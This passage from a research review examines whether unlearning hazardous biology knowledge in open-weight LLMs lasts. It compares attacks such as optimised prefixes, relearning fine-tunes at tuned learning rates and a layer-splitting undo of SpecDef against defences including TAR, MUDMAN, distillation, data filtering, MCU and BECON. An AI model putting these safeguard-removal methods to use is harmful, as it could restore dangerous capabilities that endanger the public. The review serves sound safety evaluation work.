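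The objection to the prefix is that it could, in principle, contain the answers. Feng and colleagues estimate that answering 55% of about 1,300 four-choice questions takes roughly 1,430 bits of information. A prefix of 100 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), each drawn from a vocabulary of about 32,000, can hold about 1,500 bits.

Łucki's team optimised their prefix on six questions, whose correct letters amount to 12 bits. The search had no access to the other answers, so the prefix couldn't encode them, even though it had room for them. At most, the search could have found some general trick for doing better on tests.

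Feng and colleagues have some evidence that a prefix can raise a model's score without undoing any unlearning. They trained a small Llama until it had memorised the WMDP biology test, then optimised a prefix on that model using seven questions. The prefix also raised the accuracy of the ordinary Llama, which had not had this extra training, from 39.9% to 53.8%. They concluded that the prefix had injected knowledge, but it could equally have helped the ordinary model use knowledge it already had, since no one had unlearned anything from it. Łucki's team don't report what their prefix does to the original Zephyr, so some of the 24 points it restored to the RMU model may have nothing to do with unlearning. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning research, cites a similar warning about attacks that optimise a model's numerical inputs directly instead of choosing words.

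This objection mostly doesn't apply to the other tests in Łucki et al. Logit Lens and the removal of directions leave the weights unchanged. Pruning only deletes some weights, though this means the team's claim that only fine-tuning modifies them isn't quite right. The team computed the removed directions as simple averages and never searched for values that produced correct answers, so the counting argument has little force against them, even though they consist of many thousands of numbers.

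Feng and colleagues' other complaint does apply to all five tests, because all five score a model by the letter it picks. With the prefix, the RMU model picked the right letter 53.9% of the time but produced the right answer in its own words only 26.3% of the time. Fine-tuning also restored much less when Feng's team scored the text of the answers, especially for NPO. The format also affected which method looked better. In a test that searched for a short string to draw out each written answer, RMU protected the knowledge better than NPO, the reverse of Łucki's ranking.

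A researcher who posted a project on LessWrong in 2026 first tested whether unlearning might simply be a form of refusal, using six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Earlier work had found that a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal. If so, removing that direction should bring the knowledge back. Only one of the six models, a variant of RMU, had a refusal direction clean enough to test. Removing it cut refusals from 98% to zero, but the WMDP score didn't improve. In that model at least, unlearning and refusal are separate mechanisms, even if similar attacks defeat both.

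The same researcher then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which contain no biology for the models to learn. The standard RMU model's score on hazardous biology rose from 28.1% to 69.5%, close to the original model's 73.2%, while its general ability fell slightly. That is hard to explain unless the knowledge was still there. But the researcher also read a small sample of the two RMU models' responses in which an attack on their activations had changed the answer, and only 40% to 47% included reasoning that supported the answer. The others contradicted themselves, became incoherent, or gave the right letter without supporting reasoning.

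## Can removal be made to last when the weights are public?

A company that runs its own model can filter its inputs and outputs, watch for suspicious customers and close their accounts. Once it publishes the weights, it loses these controls. Anyone can download the model, delete any filters and fine-tune it for as long as they can afford. If an attempt ruins the model, they can start again from a fresh copy. The only protection left is what is built into the weights, and Łucki and colleagues' fine-tuning runs suggest that standard unlearning provides little.

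No defence can make removal permanent, because an attacker with enough text and computing power can teach a model almost anything. The realistic aim is to make restoring the knowledge take about as much text and computing power as teaching it to a model that never had it. Some researchers have tried to do this by training models to withstand fine-tuning, and others have built models whose weights never held the knowledge.

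### Training against simulated attacks

TAR (tampering attack resistance) is the best-known attempt to make a model withstand fine-tuning. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a month before Łucki et al. appeared. Its developers attack the model over and over while they train it. They first apply an ordinary safeguard, which need not be robust, and then repeat these steps 750 times:

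1. Copy the current model and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how the attacked copy handles hazardous text.
3. Work out which change to the copy's weights would make it handle that text worse, and apply the change to the original model.
4. In the same update, train the original model on harmless text, so that it keeps its general ability.

Formally, the developers look for weights θ that minimise

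$$\lambda_{\text{TR}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}} \left[ \mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta)) \right] \; + \; \lambda_{\text{retain}} \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The first term, averaged over the simulated attacks, is small when the model stays safe after an attack. The second is small when the model still predicts harmless text well and its activations on that text stay close to what they were. The two λs set how much each term counts. Applying the copy's change directly to the original is a shortcut, since the exact calculation would trace each weight's influence through the whole attack.

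The choice of measure in step 2 mattered a great deal. TAR trains the attacked copy to be as uncertain as possible about the next word, and with this measure the model eventually learned to frustrate the simulated attack throughout. When the measure was the more obvious one, the attacker's own training error, the model learned to make that error explode for the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered.

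Tamirisa and colleagues tested the result on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, which ran for 500 steps by default. The table shows percentage accuracy for the biology version. "General knowledge" means MMLU without the biology-related subjects.

| Model | General knowledge | WMDP biology before attack | WMDP biology after attack (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
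| RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

On average, the attacks recovered about 17% of the accuracy that TAR had removed and 86% of what RMU had removed. But TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score by more than 12 points. The full damage may be greater, since TAR models wrote poorly in Che and colleagues' tests.

The average also makes the defence look stronger than it is, because an attacker needs only one attack that works. Tamirisa and colleagues report that TAR gave uneven protection against methods that train only a small number of weights, and weak protection at some learning rates (how far each training step moves the weights) that were not used in its training. They expected later work to close these gaps easily. When they used TAR to protect refusals instead of removing knowledge, the gain was modest. After tampering, harmful prompts still succeeded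 64% of the time, compared with 73% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) were sceptical of such results. Three of them, Boyi Wei, Yangsibo Huang and Peter Henderson, had also co-written Łucki et al. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, first posted in December 2024, they re-examined TAR and a similar defence. They found that attacks a defence had withstood could succeed after small changes, such as a new random seed or different fine-tuning software. They caution against relying too heavily on these defences "in their current state", and ask researchers to limit their claims to attackers they have clearly defined and rigorously tested against.

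In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) suggest that simulated attacks help because ordinary unlearning switches off the parts of the network that hold the knowledge. Once off, those parts no longer affect the output, so further unlearning can't erase them. A simulated attack switches them back on so that training can act on them. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits the evidence that unlearning tends to hide knowledge.

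Their method, MUDMAN, also simulates attacks, but it adjusts a weight only if the adjustment that worsens performance on the forget set would also improve performance on the retain set. The team reports a 40% improvement over TAR, but they compared it with a version of TAR that lacked the initial safeguard, on models of at most a billion parameters. They also ran hundreds of trials to find the best settings for each defence while keeping the relearning attack fixed, whereas a security test should fix the defence and search for the best attack.

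### Building models that never held the knowledge

Another option is to copy the unlearned model's behaviour into fresh weights, which Lee and colleagues (2025) tried in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. As an idealised case, they first took a model with an unwanted ability and trained it to imitate a model that had never learned that ability. A little fine-tuning still brought the ability back, which supports Łucki and colleagues' argument that matching outputs don't prove an ability has been removed.

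Lee and colleagues found that unlearning is much harder to reverse after distillation, in which a new model with random weights is trained only on the unlearned model's outputs. The new model starts with no knowledge, so it should learn the visible behaviour without the hidden knowledge. Distillation can only work as well as the unlearning before it, though, because the new model will learn any hazardous knowledge that still appears in the outputs.

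Training a whole new model takes a lot of compute, so they also developed UNDO, which takes less. It partly scrambles the unlearned model's weights with noise, then trains the damaged copy to imitate the undamaged one. Adding more noise makes the result more robust, but the copy then takes more compute to repair. On synthetic language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest setting matched a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute. UNDO also made unlearning more robust on WMDP. It still takes far more compute than RMU, which briefly adjusts three layers.

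In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered material related to biological threats out of the pretraining data and trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over ten times as much as defences added after training could withstand. The team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

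Developers have to filter the data before pretraining, so filtering can't help with a model that already exists. The filtered models could also still use hazardous information that someone gave them, for example through a search tool. This matters more for a capable model, which can make better use of a document it has never seen. Barez and colleagues' worry that a model could rebuild removed knowledge also applies to filtering.

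### When attackers tune the learning rate

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (February 2026), Rosati, Zeng and colleagues tested ten earlier defences with relearning attacks at several learning rates. They report how many training steps each model took to score above 60% on WMDP biology. The longest attacks ran for 510 steps. The table shows six of their models, with the final score in brackets for any that never passed 60%.

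| Model | Accuracy before attack | Steps at lowest learning rate | Steps at highest learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, nothing removed | 48% | 93 | 10 |
| ELM | 20% | 120 | 20 |
| RMU | 26% | over 510 (56%) | 23 |
| NPO | 28% | over 510 (51%) | 46 |
| TAR | 29% | over 510 (31%) | 66 |
| *Deep Ignorance*, strong filter | 41% | over 510 (48%) | 126 |

For the filtered model, the lowest rate is higher than for the others, because even its unfiltered counterpart learned nothing at the slower ones.

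All ten defences failed at some learning rate. A tester who tried only the lowest rate would have thought TAR worked, since its score rose by less than two points in 510 steps. At the next rate up, the score passed 60% after about 126 steps.

As with Che and colleagues' attacks, a restored score doesn't prove that the knowledge was still in the weights. The ordinary Llama started at 48% and also passed 60% within 93 steps, although nobody had removed anything from it. Some of the gain in every row may come from getting used to the test. The filtered model presumably had to learn much of the material for the first time. It lasted longest at the highest rate, but it is a different model from the others, so the step counts aren't strictly comparable.

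A step count means little without the learning rate, the training text, the amount of text in each step and the score that counts as recovery. So the filtered model's 126 steps here don't necessarily contradict the 10,000 steps that O'Brien and colleagues report. A claim that a defence "withstands 500 steps" is also hard to interpret without these details.

Rosati and colleagues also built their own defence, SpecDef, which makes fine-tuning unstable. It multiplies parts of a few weight matrices by a huge factor and inserts layers that cancel the effect, so the model's outputs barely change. If the factor is large enough, ordinary fine-tuning wrecks the model at every learning rate the team tried. Applying SpecDef to ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model takes under 15 seconds.

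They then proved that an informed attacker can undo it. If the largest factor in the weights is *M*, the attacker can split each layer into *k* layers and reduce the factor to

$$M^{1/k}$$

Replacing each layer with three reduces a factor of a million to 100 and triples the number of layers in the model. The team acknowledges that the attacker can also simply merge the inserted layers back into their neighbours. Under some technical assumptions, the proof covers a broad class of defences that work by slowing down training. SpecDef could still be useful against accidental damage, when someone fine-tunes a model without meaning to remove its safeguards.

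### Two newer defences and their attack budgets

Two defences published after that re-test report better results. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) posted the first of them in May, in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They found that a few directions account for most of the variation in a model's activations, and that unlearning mainly changes those dominant directions. Relearning then reverses these changes first. According to their simplified theory, the share of the change that relearning has reversed along a direction is roughly

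$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma^2 T}$$

where σ² is how much the activations vary along that direction, *T* is the number of attack steps and *c* is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance would take a hundred times as many steps to recover. Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), therefore moves the changes into directions with little variance.

Xiao and colleagues used Deeb and Roger's test, which scores the model only on the fifth of the removed material that the attacker didn't retrain on. Adding MCU to RMU alone lowered biology accuracy after the attack only from 49.8% to 48.7%. The best combination kept accuracy to 26.4%, close to guessing, with almost no loss on MMLU.

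Most of that protection came from other parts of the combination, however. Without MCU, the combination still held accuracy to 29.7%, largely because of an earlier technique by two of MUDMAN's creators. The biology set has only 144 questions, so the held-out fifth contains about 29, and a gap of three points is about one question. MCU's advantage is clearer in cybersecurity, where it lowered accuracy after the attack from 37.2% to 31.6%. MCU also held up when the attacker trained the model to reproduce the original model's activations. This is encouraging, but the attacker had only a few hundred short sentences to train on.

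Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) take another approach in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, from November. Fine-tuning moves the weights in whatever direction reduces the training error fastest. Their method, BECON, tries to set the released model's weights so that no small change reduces the error on harmful text by much, and an attacker's first fine-tuning steps achieve little.

They added BECON to NPO and attacked Zephyr-7B by fine-tuning it on samples from the forget set. After fine-tuning on 60 samples, the model unlearned with NPO alone rose to 63% on WMDP biology, while the model unlearned with NPO and BECON reached only 36%. The difference is large, but they ran this test at only one learning rate.

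In a separate test, Nguyen and colleagues measured whether Llama-2-7B would comply with harmful requests, varying the learning rate and length of the attack. The model gave harmful replies to 1% of the test questions after 5 passes through the attacker's data and 52.5% after 100 passes, close to TAR's 54.9%. They write that BECON "slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it".

An attack with 60 samples reasonably models someone with little data or patience, or a customer who fine-tunes through a company's service that limits what they can upload. But someone who has downloaded the weights can collect a full set of biology papers and try many learning rates. Neither MCU nor BECON has yet been shown to stop such a person from restoring hazardous knowledge.

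Attackers may also come to need less skill. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that they can ask an AI model for help with the engineering. Tamper resistance then depends mostly on how much an attack costs. This is a particular problem for defences like SpecDef, which are weak against anyone who knows how they work.

### Testing the worst case before release

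When OpenAI prepared to release its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make them, rather than relying on removal. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They trained it to browse the web for biology tasks and to solve hacking challenges in a coding environment.

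The resulting models did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its threshold for high risk in both areas. In biology, gpt-oss added at most a little to what other open-weight models already made available. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

This kind of test is more useful for a release decision than a low WMDP score, because it doesn't depend on any safeguard surviving. Its result holds only if OpenAI's researchers drew as much capability out of the model as later attackers will, and those attackers will have better tools and more time. If they get further, the company can't recall the weights. The result was also reassuring because the model's abilities were limited, so the same test could give a very different result for a stronger model.

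Other developers have published much less. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a set of tools for measuring what a model can do once someone removes its safeguards, notes that DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations for R1 or any of its other models.
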